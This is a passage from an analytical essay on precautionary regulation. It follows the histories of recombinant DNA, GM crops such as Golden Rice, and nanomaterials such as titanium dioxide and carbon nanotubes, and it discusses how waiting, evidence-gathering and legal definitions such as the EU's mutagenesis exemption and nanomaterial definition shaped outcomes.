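Critics of GM regulation make a far more serious charge about Golden Rice, which is genetically modified to produce beta-carotene in the grain. The body turns beta-carotene into vitamin A, and a lack of vitamin A blinds and kills many children in poor countries. Scientists announced the first version in 2000. In 2021, the Philippines became the first country to approve it for commercial growing, but a court there revoked the approval in 2024.

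In 2014 Justus Wesseler, who also co-wrote the sugar beet study, and David Zilberman estimated that India had lost about 1.4 million years of healthy life over the previous decade because Golden Rice was delayed. They too used option value, and calculated that Indian regulators would have had to believe the rice carried costs of at least $199 million a year to justify holding it back. Ingo Potrykus, one of the rice's inventors, blamed regulation for deaths and blindness that it could have prevented.

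The estimate depends on a rice having been ready for farmers to grow and families to eat, which the anthropologist Glenn Davis Stone and the development researcher Dominic Glover disputed. The version announced in 2000 contained little beta-carotene, and a much richer one followed only in 2005. Breeders then had to cross the trait into varieties that Asian farmers would want. In 2014 the International Rice Research Institute, which led much of this work, reported that its leading candidate had yielded less on average than comparable local varieties in Philippine trials. Indian researchers later found that the inserted DNA in the same line had disrupted a gene needed for normal growth, leaving the plants stunted and pale.

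Supporters can reply that regulation made the agronomy harder. Each insertion of the genes needs its own safety file, so breeders had a strong incentive to settle on one early, and they lost years when it turned out badly. That seems plausible, but it makes it even harder to tell how much of the delay regulators caused. The case shows that waiting can lead to deaths, which the sugar beet figures leave out. The figure of 1.4 million is much less reliable, because it treats a crop still in development as one that governments were refusing to allow.

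### Titanium dioxide in food

Regulators can also leave people exposed for a long time before asking the right question. For decades, manufacturers used titanium dioxide, a white pigment, to brighten sweets, icing and chewing gum. Some of its particles are small enough to count as nanoparticles. Rasmussen and colleagues explain that certain nanoparticles can cross barriers in the body, including the lining of the gut, that stop larger particles, and may then harm organs far from where they entered.

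In 2021 the European Food Safety Authority concluded that it could no longer consider the pigment titanium dioxide safe in food, because it could not rule out damage to DNA and so could not set a safe daily amount. The EU banned the additive in 2022, with a six-month transition. British and Canadian authorities reviewed the evidence and did not think it justified a ban.

Titanium dioxide is a better example of a product with small benefits than of proven harm from acting late, because nobody has shown that eating it made anyone ill. The pigment makes food whiter, and most manufacturers could do without it. When a product offers so little, even a small chance of irreversible harm is enough to justify waiting for evidence, and companies could have produced more of that evidence before several generations of children had eaten the pigment. The EU could also easily reverse its ban if later studies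 showed the pigment was safe.

### Long carbon nanotubes

The evidence of danger is stronger for some carbon nanotubes. In the 2008 mouse experiment, long tubes caused asbestos-like inflammation, but researchers had put them directly into the body, so it remained unclear whether inhaled tubes would reach the same tissue and do the same damage.

Later work partly answered this. In 2014 the International Agency for Research on Cancer classified the rigid Mitsui-7 nanotubes as possibly carcinogenic to humans, and found too little evidence to classify other nanotubes. In 2016 Kasai and colleagues reported a study in which rats breathed Mitsui-7 for two years. Lung cancers increased in males at the two higher of three doses and in females at the highest. None of the rats developed mesothelioma, the cancer of the lining of the lungs that asbestos is known to cause.

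These findings are good grounds for protecting workers from long, rigid nanotubes, but much weaker grounds for restricting every kind. They come from animals, and no one has found a comparable excess of cancer in people who work with nanotubes. Such an excess could take decades to appear, as mesothelioma usually does after someone breathes in asbestos. If nanotubes caused a similar disease, a regulator who waited for cases among workers would learn of it long after most of the exposure had taken place.

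## Whether waiting produces the evidence

In the worked example, waiting a year was very valuable if it brought evidence, but otherwise it was a loss. Officials who postpone a decision often say they are waiting for the science, but someone has to produce it. For the three technologies, governments tried paying scientists to test whether the feared event would happen, running large trials before deciding, asking companies for data, and ordering companies to provide it.

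### Testing the fear behind the moratorium

The recombinant DNA controversy began with the fear that a gut bacterium carrying the genes of a tumour virus might spread cancer. A moratorium could not show whether this was possible, because it stopped the experiments that would have shown it. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, quotes the French biologist Philippe Kourilsky, who asked how anyone could find out the reality "without taking a minimum of risk".

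Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin, virologists at the NIH, took that risk under the strictest containment available, after opponents had tried to stop the experiment in court. They chose polyoma, a virus that infects mice very easily and causes tumours in newborn hamsters. Even a tiny infection leaves antibodies in a mouse's blood, so the researchers could detect one without waiting for the animal to fall ill. They inserted the virus's complete DNA into a plasmid, put the plasmid into a weakened strain of *E. coli*, and gave the living bacteria to mice by mouth or injection.

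None of the mice became infected. The viral DNA could infect mice again once the researchers cut it out of the plasmid, so damage to the DNA did not explain the result. The researchers also put polyoma DNA into a virus that attacks bacteria. A single copy did not infect mice, but two copies joined end to end infected some mice when injected, though far less efficiently than polyoma itself does. A cell can recover a complete viral genome from two joined copies, whereas a single copy is interrupted where it was spliced in.

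Rowe and Martin's group published these results in 1979, and most biologists found them reassuring. Barbara Rosenberg and Lee Simon argued in *Nature* that December that the infections deserved more attention than they had received. Critics also complained that the experiments had used bacteria bred to die outside the laboratory. Feeding mice a strain that cannot settle in the gut shows little about what would happen if the viral DNA passed to a hardier strain that lives there. Other NIH-funded researchers had found that weakened bacteria survived longer than expected in human volunteers, and nobody had tested whether the bacteria passed genes to the oxygen-avoiding microbes that make up most of the gut's population.

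These objections were reasonable, but much narrower than the fears of 1974. The experiment had turned an argument about cancer epidemics into one about particular strains and routes of transfer, which further experiments could investigate. But it had tested only one virus, and it could not show whether a bacterium making a toxin or hormone would be dangerous.

The results came nearly five years after the moratorium letter, partly because the safety experiment was itself subject to the containment rules. Rowe and Martin had to wait for a P4 laboratory and a certified weakened strain.

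### What the infection specialists already knew

Some of the most influential evidence came more quickly, from a meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977. Specialists in gut infections and bacterial genetics met there to consider whether anyone could accidentally turn *E. coli* K-12, the usual laboratory strain, into a dangerous germ. In earlier studies, volunteers had swallowed K-12, and it had failed to establish itself in their intestines. Researchers had also tried and failed to make it fully virulent by deliberately adding genes known to help other bacteria cause disease. This suggested that a biologist inserting a random piece of frog DNA was unlikely to make it dangerous by accident.

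According to Talbot, the consensus was that K-12 is harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA cannot convert it into a pathogen. The workshop's chairman, Sherwood Gorbach, reported a narrower conclusion to the NIH, that K-12 could not become an *epidemic* pathogen. Some participants objected that this did not cover a laboratory worker who fell ill without infecting anyone else, or the transfer of genes to wild strains. Much of the later dispute was about these possibilities.

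When the molecular biologists met at Asilomar, specialists already had most of the evidence later presented at Falmouth, or could easily have got it. The evidence was delayed because the biologists did not ask them, which supports Fredrickson's complaint that the biologists brought in too few experts on infection.

The NIH issued its first major revision of the Guidelines in December 1978, before the polyoma results appeared in print. According to Talbot, it proposed a formal plan for studying the risks in April 1979, adopted it in September, held a workshop the following April and finished the first update in June 1981. Ideally, a regulator that wanted to base its rules on evidence would have drawn up such a plan in 1976, when it issued the original Guidelines.

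Meanwhile, biologists were producing evidence through their ordinary work. Talbot reported in 1983 that thousands of laboratories had made millions of recombinant clones without demonstrating any actual hazard. That is good evidence against common or dramatic accidents, but much weaker evidence against rare ones or slow diseases that nobody was looking for. Time helped because scientists were using the technology under containment, and a longer moratorium would have prevented them from producing this evidence.

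### Britain's farm-scale trials

The British government commissioned one of the largest ecological experiments ever done on farmland before deciding whether to allow three kinds of GM crop. Beet, maize and oilseed rape had been modified to survive broad-spectrum weedkillers. Conservationists feared that farmers would use the weedkillers to clear fields so thoroughly that insects and birds would lose the weeds they fed on. Small trials and studies of the plants alone could not settle the question, because the feared damage would come from how farmers managed the crops. In the late 1990s the industry agreed not to grow the crops commercially while researchers ran the experiment.

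The Farm Scale Evaluations, as the trials were called, began in 2000 and used about 60 to 70 fields for each crop. Farmers sowed half of each field with a conventional variety, which they sprayed as usual, and the other half with the GM variety, which they sprayed with the weedkiller it was engineered to tolerate. The halves were assigned at random. Ecologists then counted weeds, seeds in the soil, and insects and other small animals, in the crop and along the field edges. They had chosen the number of fields so that they would probably detect a difference of 50 per cent or more.

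They published the results for the spring-sown crops in October 2003 and those for winter rape in 2005:

| Crop | Weeds in the GM half | Bees and butterflies in the GM half |
|---|---|---|
| Beet | A third to a sixth of the conventional weight and seed production | Fewer of both |
| Spring oilseed rape | A third to a sixth of the conventional weight and seed production | Fewer butterflies |
| Maize | 82 per cent more weight late in the season | More of both at certain times |
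| Winter oilseed rape | Similar numbers overall, but fewer broad-leaved weeds and more grasses | Fewer of both |

The results for maize differed largely because conventional growers were using atrazine, a weedkiller so effective that the GM system was gentler by comparison. The EU was about to withdraw atrazine, so the comparison risked being out of date as soon as it was published. The researchers reanalysed their data and found that the advantage of GM maize would probably shrink but not disappear.

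Because of the trial results, the government said in March 2004 that it would oppose growing the GM beet and spring rape under the management used in the trials, but agreed in principle to the maize, with conditions. Bayer, which owned the maize, withdrew it within weeks, saying the conditions made it uneconomic. British farmers therefore planted none of the crops commercially, including the maize, which had done well in the trials.

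The evaluations are probably the best example in the three histories of waiting that produced the evidence regulators had said they were waiting for. The government named the disputed effect in advance, paid several million pounds for the work, and had a decision that depended on the result. But the trials did not test food safety or settle how far the genes would spread, and they could not show whether the same crops could be sprayed in less harmful ways. Nor did they resolve sugar beet's possible effect on wild relatives, the irreversible cost that Demont and colleagues could not estimate.

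### Asking nanomaterial companies to volunteer

Officials dealing with nanomaterials lacked even basic information about who was making what. In summer 2005, researchers working for Defra, the British environment department, tried to compile a list from company websites, directories and personal contacts. Defra's *A scoping study into the manufacture and use of nanomaterials* records that they often could not find out what a company made, how much it made or what the material was used for. Some firms on lists of nanotechnology companies seemed to sell only larger particles. The researchers recommended a register run by industry or government.

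Defra (2006) explained that it had so little evidence about the risks that it found it difficult to judge whether existing controls covered nanomaterials or what else might be necessary. It therefore chose a voluntary scheme, inviting companies and universities to send in whatever data they had, in a flexible format, for two years from September 2006. In Science Media Centre's *scientists respond to DEFRA's nanotechnology voluntary reporting scheme*, Gabriel Aeppli, director of the London Centre for Nanotechnology, welcomed the scheme because the paperwork should not deter innovation. The Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering broadly supported it, provided it did not delay the safety research they had called for.

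Seven months after Defra launched its voluntary reporting scheme for nanomaterials, it had received six submissions and expected more (Bergeson 2007, *Few Submissions Made Under UK's Voluntary Reporting Scheme*). The total reached nine that year and was still nine in May 2008 (Bergeson 2008, *DEFRA Posts Sixth Quarterly Report on the Voluntary Reporting Scheme*). An advisory committee thought clearer guidance would help. When the scheme closed, it had received eleven submissions, nine from industry and two from universities (CSEP Library 2009). British regulators were still trying to find the companies in 2012 and 2013, when they surveyed 268 organisations and 66 confirmed that they made, used or distributed nanomaterials (Bergeson 2013, *UK Creates List of Nano Stakeholders*).

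The EPA tried harder, contacting more than 150 companies and 11 trade associations and promoting the idea at more than 30 meetings before it launched its Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program in January 2008. The program had a basic part, in which companies submitted information they already had, and an "in-depth" part, in which they would work with the agency to produce new test data.

The EPA's *Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program Interim Report* (2009) lists 123 materials that 29 companies and associations had reported by December 2008. Most submissions described the material, its uses and how workers handled it, but very few included studies of toxicity or of what happened to the material in the environment. Only four companies had agreed to take part in the in-depth part of the program. The EPA inferred that most companies "are not inclined to voluntarily test their nanoscale materials".

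The EPA estimated that companies' submissions left out about 90 per cent of the nanomaterials likely to be on the market. The estimate is rough because the EPA compared the submissions with a suppliers' database and an inventory of consumer products, neither designed for the purpose, and did not exclude foreign suppliers. But even if the true figure were 70 per cent, the submissions would not have been enough to judge the industry, especially since companies with worrying results had the most reason not to report them.

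The EPA nevertheless called the programme a success. It had learned which materials were still in research laboratories, and it had found several makers of nanotubes and fullerenes (hollow carbon molecules) that should have been notifying it under existing law. Under the same law, the agency had received more than 50 notices of new nanoscale chemicals since 2005, and each notice allowed it to restrict exposure or demand tests. The Environmental Defense Fund's *EPA's Voluntary Reporting Program Fails to Deliver Data* (2009) accused the agency of squandering time, because its own advisers had told it more than three years earlier to start preparing compulsory measures alongside the voluntary ones.

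### Why companies stayed away

Companies had several reasons not to take part. The British researchers of 2005 suspected that companies feared losing trade secrets and patents, or that regulators would interfere with their research. Public image mattered too. *Nanotechnology-Related Environment, Health, and Safety Research* (Schmidt, 2009) cites an investment analyst who had noticed companies telling shareholders that they did not use nanomaterials. An industry spokesman said campaigners' warnings discouraged firms from being open about their products.

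Small companies often lacked the people to do the work. Groves, Frater and colleagues (2009), in *An examination of the nature and application among the nanotechnologies industries*, studied how 78 companies active in Britain reported on their social responsibilities, and interviewed 15 private-sector participants. They list cost, intellectual property and a shortage of expertise among the obstacles to voluntary measures. Most of the companies they interviewed did take a precautionary approach to workplace risks, which regulations already required them to manage.

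The basic problem was that a company bore the whole burden of reporting but shared the benefit with everyone else. A company that reported a hazard might attract regulation and lawsuits while a competitor that stayed silent went on selling the same material. If the company found no hazard, the competitor could benefit from the reassurance without reporting anything itself. Better guidance would not have changed that. Companies also did not become much more forthcoming as the industry matured. When researchers invited 601 companies to describe their safety practices in 2019, only 57 responded, according to *Results of the 2019 Survey of Engineered Nanomaterial Occupational Health and Safety*.

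### Ordering companies to report

Berkeley, California, introduced the first compulsory scheme in December 2006. The city required businesses that made or used manufactured nanoparticles to disclose what they knew about the particles' toxicity and how they would handle them safely. The rule applied to few businesses, and the city's most important nanotechnology laboratories, at the University of California and a federal research centre, were largely outside its authority. Berkeley showed that a government could demand this information before everyone accepted a definition, but the city learned little about the industry.

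France went much further. *National Survey of Workplaces Handling and Manufacturing Nanomaterials* dates the French reporting requirement to 2012 and gives the threshold as 100 grams a year, far below the tonne at which REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, starts to apply. Anyone who produces, imports or distributes more than that must declare the substance, quantity and uses annually. In the first year the government received more than 3,400 declarations, while Britain had received eleven submissions in two years. The French declarations covered about 500,000 tonnes made or imported, and the largest quantities were of familiar materials such as silica and carbon black, which is used in tyres.

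The French register was better at finding nanomaterials than at showing whether they were dangerous. Companies did not have to test anything, though officials could ask them for hazard data they already held. Registration was compulsory, but nobody checked the entries well enough. When France's health and safety agency reviewed the register in 2020, it found that many companies had described their particles poorly or left out details, which made the data hard to use in assessing risks.

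After its voluntary programme, the EPA made reporting mandatory. Its 2017 rule requires manufacturers and processors of certain nanoscale materials to report once on each material's identity, quantity, uses and exposure, along with any health and environmental data they have. To estimate the paperwork when it proposed the rule, the EPA forecast 1,823 reports from 295 companies over three years (*Supporting Statement for a Request for OMB Review*, 2015). That is about 15 times the number of materials that companies had volunteered by December 2008, but it is not a count of the reports that arrived. The proposal exempted some small firms and asked only for what a company knew or could reasonably find out, so a company that had never tested its material could comply by saying so.

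REACH is the only one of these measures that requires companies to produce safety data in order to sell. It yielded little data on nanomaterials while its wording remained ambiguous. In 2012 the European Commission counted only seven registrations in which a company had used the optional box to identify its substance as a nanomaterial. Clearer requirements took effect in 2020, but soon afterwards the European Chemicals Agency complained that it had received updates for only a small fraction of the nanomaterials it expected. REACH also misses materials that each company makes in very small amounts, including many novel ones.

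### The cost of testing everything

Jae-Young Choi, Gurumurthy Ramachandran and Milind Kandlikar (2009) estimated the cost of testing all the nanomaterials then existing in the United States. They collected data on 329 American nanotechnology firms and took the price of each test from figures prepared for REACH. They estimated that testing would cost $249 million if most materials were safe and needed only simple screening, and $1.18 billion if every material needed long-term animal studies. Nanowerk's *Calculating the costs of testing for nanotechnology risks* (2009) explains that companies did not disclose how much they spent on investigating hazards, so the researchers assumed different levels of spending for firms of different sizes.

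On those assumptions, thorough testing would take 34 to 53 years. These figures mainly reflect how little money the researchers assumed companies would spend, though people often quote them as a measure of how slow the science is. $1.18 billion over 34 to 53 years is about $22 million to $35 million a year. An industry that spent $118 million a year could pay for the same tests in a decade, if there were enough laboratories. The estimate also covers a fixed list of materials, and companies were introducing new ones all the time.

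Choi and colleagues favoured a tiered approach over testing everything, with cheap tests and exposure data identifying the materials that need expensive studies. Technology Law Source reports their finding that less stringent approaches that still took the risks seriously would cut the total cost by about 40 per cent. Tiered testing depends on knowing which materials are on the market and who is exposed to them, so a register like France's is useful even though it contains little toxicity data.

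More public money would not necessarily have solved the problem. In 2006 the American government counted 246 projects, worth $68 million, on nanotechnology's health, safety and environmental effects. That was about two to three times the annual spending implied by Choi's estimate. But when a National Research Council panel reviewed the government's strategy in 2009, one of its members told Schmidt that many of the projects did not really address safety. Andrew Maynard, science adviser to a nanotechnology policy project in Washington, said scientists were following their own interests, which did not match what regulators needed to know. The NIH had avoided this mismatch with polyoma by starting from the feared accident and designing an experiment to test for it.

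Evidence arrived fastest when somebody had chosen the question and a decision depended on the answer. British officials could not decide on the GM crops, and companies could not sell them, until the trials were finished, so both had reason to want the results. Nanomaterial companies were already selling their products, and many had more to lose than gain from a study. A regulator can change that by requiring data before allowing sales, as REACH does, but companies then have to pay for tests before the product earns anything.

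Some studies will be slow no matter who funds them, especially studies of cancer among workers who handle nanotubes. Researchers can shorten the wait by recording now who handles a material, since otherwise nobody will know whom to examine later.

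## Whether early rules aimed at the right thing

An early rule needs a trigger that officials can check straight away, such as the use of a laboratory technique or the size of a particle. Lawmakers are worried about harm, which nobody can measure yet, so they have to assume that the trigger and the harm go together. The EU assumed this about techniques when it legislated on GMOs, and about size when it defined nanomaterials. Some early writers on nanotechnology focused instead on a scenario they feared, in which machines copied themselves out of control, and wrote guidelines to prevent it.

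### The exemption for older mutagenesis

The EU's 2001 directive defines a GMO by the process used to make it and adds lists of particular methods. It applies in full to organisms made by inserting recombinant DNA but exempts those made by mutagenesis (deliberately causing mutations).

Plant breeders had used mutagenesis for decades. They expose seeds to radiation or chemicals that change the DNA at random in many places, grow the seeds, and keep the few plants with a useful new trait. They have released more than 3,000 crop varieties this way, and lawmakers did not want to put them all through GMO approval. In the directive's recitals, the lawmakers explained that it should not cover techniques that had conventionally been used in many applications and had "a long safety record", but in the list of exemptions they wrote only "mutagenesis".

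The shorter wording caused little trouble until researchers could choose where a mutation would happen. Gene editing uses a molecular tool such as CRISPR to cut a plant's DNA at one place, and the cell often makes a small error as it repairs the cut. The resulting plant may differ from its parent by a few letters of DNA and contain nothing from another species. This is mutagenesis in the ordinary sense, and it is far more precise than radiation. Swedish officials concluded in 2015 that some of these plants fell outside the GMO law, and the Swedish plant scientist Stefan Jansson began growing edited cabbages.

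### Case C-528/16

Confédération paysanne, a French farmers' union, and eight other groups wanted the French government to drop its exemption for mutagenesis and ban oilseed rape made herbicide-tolerant by that method. A French court asked the EU's Court of Justice what the directive required, and the Court of Justice ruled on 25 July 2018.

The judges began with the definition of a GMO. Causing mutations with chemicals or radiation alters genetic material in a way that does not occur naturally, so even the older mutant varieties are GMOs. Whether the edited plants needed approval therefore depended on the exemption for certain mutation methods. The judges said they had to read an exemption narrowly and in light of lawmakers' stated reason for it. This one covered only methods with conventional uses and a long safety record, which ruled out those developed mostly since 2001.

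The judges also reasoned that editing a plant's genes directly could have effects like those of inserting a foreign gene, and that it could let breeders produce new varieties much faster and in larger numbers than random mutation allows. They did not find that any edited plant was dangerous, but concluded that the risks might be similar to those of other GMOs and that a blanket exemption would conflict with the precautionary principle.

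Michal Bobek, the advocate general who advised the Court, had read the directive differently. He had concluded that lawmakers exempted mutagenesis as a category, including methods not yet invented. The ruling dismayed many biologists. EU Law Analysis (2018) quotes Jansson saying of his cabbage, "Yesterday it wasn't a GMO, and now it's a GMO," and reports that some called the ruling "catastrophic" or "absurd".

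The lawmakers of 2001 deserved much of the derision, because they had used a method's age as a stand-in for its safety. This was reasonable while the old methods were familiar and the main new one put foreign DNA into plants. Once gene editing arrived, a plant with one known mutation needed a full dossier, even though a plant with hundreds of unknown mutations needed no approval. A method developed after 2001 also seems unable to earn the exemption by building up a safety record, because the cut-off date is fixed. Even the old methods were not clearly defined. In 2023 the Court had to decide whether random mutagenesis still qualified for the exemption when breeders applied it to plant cells in a dish, and held that using a dish did not by itself disqualify it.

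### The case for regulating by method

Process-based rules are easier to defend than the cabbage suggests. A regulator can find out which method a developer used by asking before anything is planted, but may need years to find out what the plant does. The same rule can also cover products that nobody has thought of yet. A new method also has no safety record. Breeders and consumers have had decades to notice any problems with mutant barley but not with edited barley, and lawmakers can recognise that difference without knowing what might go wrong. European Coordination Via Campesina's *Decision of the European Court of Justice on new GMOs* (2018), a statement from a peasant farmers' organisation, welcomed the ruling on the simpler ground that all these techniques produce GMOs and so belong under GMO law.

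But this defence gets weaker as the technology develops. Laboratories can generally detect a gene inserted from an unrelated species, but they cannot tell an edited plant from a conventionally bred one with identical DNA. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026), which responded to the ruling, acknowledges this. Inspectors checking imported seed would therefore have to rely on the paperwork. The lack of a safety record is also temporary if people are using the method and someone is monitoring the results. It justifies reviewing every product of a new method for some years, but the EU's rule had no end date.

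### The EU definition of a nanomaterial

Size looks like a more objective trigger. The European Commission's *Commission Recommendation of 18 October 2011 on the definition of nanomaterial* proposed one definition for use throughout EU law. It defined a nanomaterial as a natural, incidental or manufactured material in which at least half the particles, by number, measured between 1 and 100 nanometres in one or more dimensions. The Commission based the definition solely on size, "without regard to hazard or risk".

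The European Commission acknowledged that little science supported the numbers in its definition of nanomaterials. Most people used 100 nanometres as the upper limit, but no evidence showed that this was the right limit (Rasmussen and colleagues note that the pharmaceutical industry uses 1,000). The science also didn't determine what share of the particles had to be small. The Commission's advisers had suggested a statistical test with a threshold of 0.15 per cent. The Commission thought this would cover too many common materials and chose 50 per cent, though it let lawmakers go as low as 1 per cent where they had particular concerns.

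The European Commission's 2011 definition of nanomaterial counted particles because large ones dominate a measurement by weight. The Commission's *Review of the Commission Recommendation 2011/696/EU on the definition of nanomaterial* (2022) points out that one particle a millimetre across weighs as much as a trillion particles of 100 nanometres.

The same powder can be a nanomaterial in the EU and exempt from the EPA's 2017 reporting rule in the United States, because the EU goes by the number of nano-sized particles and the EPA's exemption goes by their weight. Suppose 60 per cent of a powder's particles are spheres 50 nanometres across, which is in the nano range, and the rest are spheres of the same substance 300 nanometres across. That share makes the powder a nanomaterial in the EU. But each large sphere has 216 times the volume of a small one, so the small ones make up only about 0.7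 per cent of the weight, and the EPA's rule leaves out materials with less than 1 per cent.

Small particles are hard to count because they tend to stick together, sometimes so firmly that nobody can fully separate them. The Commission chose to count the particles inside a clump because they may behave as they would on their own, or come loose later. But many instruments detect only the clump. Babick, Mielke and colleagues (2016), in *How reliably can a material be classified as a nanomaterial?*, tested 15 materials with a wide range of sizing techniques. For one fine grade of barium sulphate, electron microscopes gave a median size of about 30 nanometres, while a method that tracks how particles drift in liquid gave about 200.

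Microscopes can also mislead. Kaolin, a clay used in paper, consists of plates that lie flat under the microscope, which hides their thickness. The median particle size in the images was about 125 nanometres, but a calculation from the clay's surface area gave 48. The definition depends on the smallest dimension, so kaolin may be a nanomaterial even though most of the techniques indicated it was not.

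### One white powder, two answers

For the food pigment titanium dioxide, the classification depended on which laboratory measured it. Scientists at Sciensano, a Belgian public institute, measured five samples and reported their methods in *Physicochemical Characterization of the Pristine E171 Food Additive* (Verleysen, Waegeneers and colleagues, 2020). Three manufacturers later measured the same samples, and *Comparative electron microscopy particle sizing of TiO2 pigments* (Theissmann, Drury and colleagues, 2024) compared the results. The figures below are the median smallest dimension of the particles in nanometres, and a median under 100 makes the powder a nanomaterial.

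| Sample | Manufacturers' three methods | Sciensano, first preparation | Sciensano, second preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 132 to 139 | 118 | 110 |
| B | 102 to 107 | 97 | 83 |
| C | 108 to 114 | 102 | 94 |
| D | 161 to 171 | 132 | 149 |
| E | 104 to 107 | 92 | 86 |

Sciensano classifies samples B and E as nanomaterials, but the manufacturers classify them as ordinary powders. Sample C's category depends on which of Sciensano's two methods is used to prepare it.

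Theissmann and colleagues, who work for pigment makers, think sample preparation is the most likely cause. Sciensano's scientists dispersed the powder in liquid with ultrasound and transferred only a tiny part of it to the microscope. Small particles stay suspended longer, so that part may have contained too many of them. The manufacturers' three methods also agree closely with one another. But the manufacturers had an interest in results above 100, and no certified reference powder exists to settle the matter. Verleysen and colleagues put the uncertainty for a similar material at 8.5 per cent, so the true value for sample B, which they measured at 97, could be anywhere from 89 to 105.

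Even a single set of images can give both answers. Theissmann and colleagues measured another titanium dioxide powder at 93 nanometres when they measured across the narrowest part of each particle, and at 101 nanometres when they used the diameter of a circle with the same area as the particle.

In *Scientific opinion on the proposed amendment of the EU specifications*, the European Food Safety Authority relied on company data to propose that the food pigment titanium dioxide should have a median particle size above 100 nanometres, just outside the Commission's definition of a nanomaterial. Two years later, the authority stopped considering the pigment safe, but it still held, in *Safety assessment of titanium dioxide (E171) as a food additive*, that fewer than half the particles were nano-sized. The EU's best-known ban on a food ingredient containing nanoparticles therefore applied to a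 pigment that, by the EU's own count, was not a nanomaterial. The authority had examined the smaller particles anyway, under separate guidance on nanotechnology.

### The late review and the American refusal

The Commission had promised to review the definition by December 2014, and in particular whether 50 per cent was too high or too low. It began gathering experience in 2013, and its research centre had published three reports by 2015. But the Commission did not consult on specific changes until 2021 and finished the review on 10 June 2022, seven and a half years late. Officials responsible for food and cosmetics, who already had their own definitions, put off aligning them with the Commission's while they waited for the review.

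The new definition changed little. The Commission kept the size range and fixed the threshold at 50 per cent, which it called a convention, removing the option of a lower one. Industry groups had complained that the definition covered materials with a long history of safe use. Campaign groups objected most strongly to the fixed threshold, arguing that even a small share of nanoparticles might be dangerous. The Commission replied to both that it wanted to pick out materials that might need different tests, not to identify dangerous ones. Regulators could still act on materials outside the definition.

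That is a fair answer, but the two purposes are hard to keep apart once lawmakers attach labels and duties to the word "nano". The World Economic Forum's *5 lessons from the past for the Fourth Industrial Revolution*, by Hilary Sutcliffe, a specialist in responsible innovation, calls the 100-nanometre cut-off "a remarkably poor predictor" of risk.

In the United States, the FDA and the EPA both chose not to define "nanomaterial". A 2011 White House memorandum advised agencies that novel properties might be a more useful guide than size alone. The FDA therefore asks whether a company engineered its product to have nanoscale dimensions, or to behave differently because of its size, even at up to 1,000 nanometres. The EPA's reporting rule covers particles of 1 to 100 nanometres only if a company makes them to have "unique and novel properties".

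A test based on novel properties is closer to what regulators care about, but each company has to judge whether its material is novel. The European Commission had avoided that test because it would be hard to enforce and its meaning would change over time. Once many companies sell a material, its properties are no longer novel, though they may be just as harmful.

### Grey goo and the Foresight guidelines

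The most famous early fear about nanotechnology was about runaway machines, not powders. In a 1986 book, the engineer Eric Drexler imagined microscopic machines that could build things atom by atom, including copies of themselves, and warned that escaped machines might consume the living world. People called the result "grey goo". Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought the idea to a wide audience in *Wired* magazine in 2000.

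The same year, the Foresight Institute, a Californian organisation that Drexler had co-founded, issued rules for preventing it. According to the institute's *Foresight Publishes Guidelines for Development of Nanotechnology* (2000), the rules came out of a February 1999 workshop in Monterey, a few miles from Asilomar. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle, who helped draft the rules, call them "crudely analogous" to the NIH Guidelines.

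The Foresight Institute's guidelines banned machines that could copy themselves in a natural environment. Designers were to make self-copying machines depend on artificial "vitamins" not found in nature, much as the NIH had required bacteria that could not live outside the laboratory. They were also to build in termination dates and encrypt each machine's instructions so that any copying error would scramble them. The Institute urged respect for public health in general terms but did not mention breathing in particles.

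Congress took up some of the same ideas. In its nanotechnology research act of 2003 it asked for a study of responsible development, and named self-replicating machines, their release into the environment and encryption among the topics. (Elsewhere in the act it told the government's research programme to consider environmental concerns more broadly.)

Toxicologists, who had known about the inflamed lungs in rats since 1990, were asking different questions. Rasmussen and colleagues report that some nanoparticles also pass from the lungs into the blood, and from the nose into the brain. A common way to predict whether a chemical will build up in animals in rivers and lakes is to measure how it divides between water and an oily liquid. That measurement is meaningless for nanoparticles because they do not dissolve and settle into a balance between the two. Regulators needed new tests for these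 problems, which encrypting blueprints would not have addressed.

The Foresight Institute eventually separated the risks of existing nanoparticles from those of future molecular manufacturing. Its new draft, *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development* (Jacobstein, 2006), discusses the risk that people might inhale nanoparticles already on sale or absorb them through the skin. It also explains that even advanced molecular manufacturing would not need machines that could replicate on their own. Some people still expected to need rules for replicators one day. *Recombinant DNA and Self-replicating Molecular Manufacturing* (Lewis, 2009) suggests an Asilomar-like conference, but only when the technology is imminent.

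Fear of grey goo probably harmed the debate more than the law, since the guidelines were voluntary and no one had built a replicator. Sutcliffe quotes a Greenpeace campaigner who wished people had worried less about nanotechnology as a whole and more about which materials were dangerous. He thought "we probably lost ten years because of this". That is one person's recollection, and he was complaining about more than grey goo. Andrew Maynard, who helped lead the American government's work on nanotechnology risks, recalls in The Conversation that experts were also working on health and environmental effects in the early 2000s.

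### Which mistakes people could have foreseen

The lawmakers of 2001 could have seen that "mutagenesis" would become ambiguous, even though they could not have predicted CRISPR. A method for making specific mutations in DNA had won a share of a Nobel Prize in 1993, and by 1999 researchers had reported making specific changes in tobacco and maize. Lawmakers had written down the condition that mattered, a long safety record. If they had put it in the exemption itself and given someone the power to decide which methods met it, the Court would have had much less to interpret.

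The Commission foresaw the weakness of its nanomaterial definition and said so in the recitals. A rough number was reasonable if officials were going to correct it within three years. Its mistake was reviewing the definition late, which left other officials waiting for a decision that changed little.

The early focus on grey goo was the most avoidable mistake, because evidence about lungs already existed when the Foresight Institute held its workshop. The participants mostly asked how to make hypothetical machines safe. Like the molecular biologists at Asilomar, they lacked knowledge that other people already had and that would have changed the discussion.

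The technique trigger was the most damaging mistake, mainly because of the requirements it imposed. A breeder whose plant counted as a GMO needed an approval that national governments were unlikely to support, whereas a company whose powder counted as a nanomaterial usually had to supply more data or change a label.

### Whether product-based triggers avoid the problem

Britain's farm-scale trials are a good argument for regulating products instead of methods, because the weedkillers used on the crops caused the damage. A crop made tolerant to weedkillers by radiation would allow similar spraying, yet it needs no GMO approval under EU law. Canada avoids this inconsistency by reviewing plants with novel traits whatever method breeders used, including mutagenesis.

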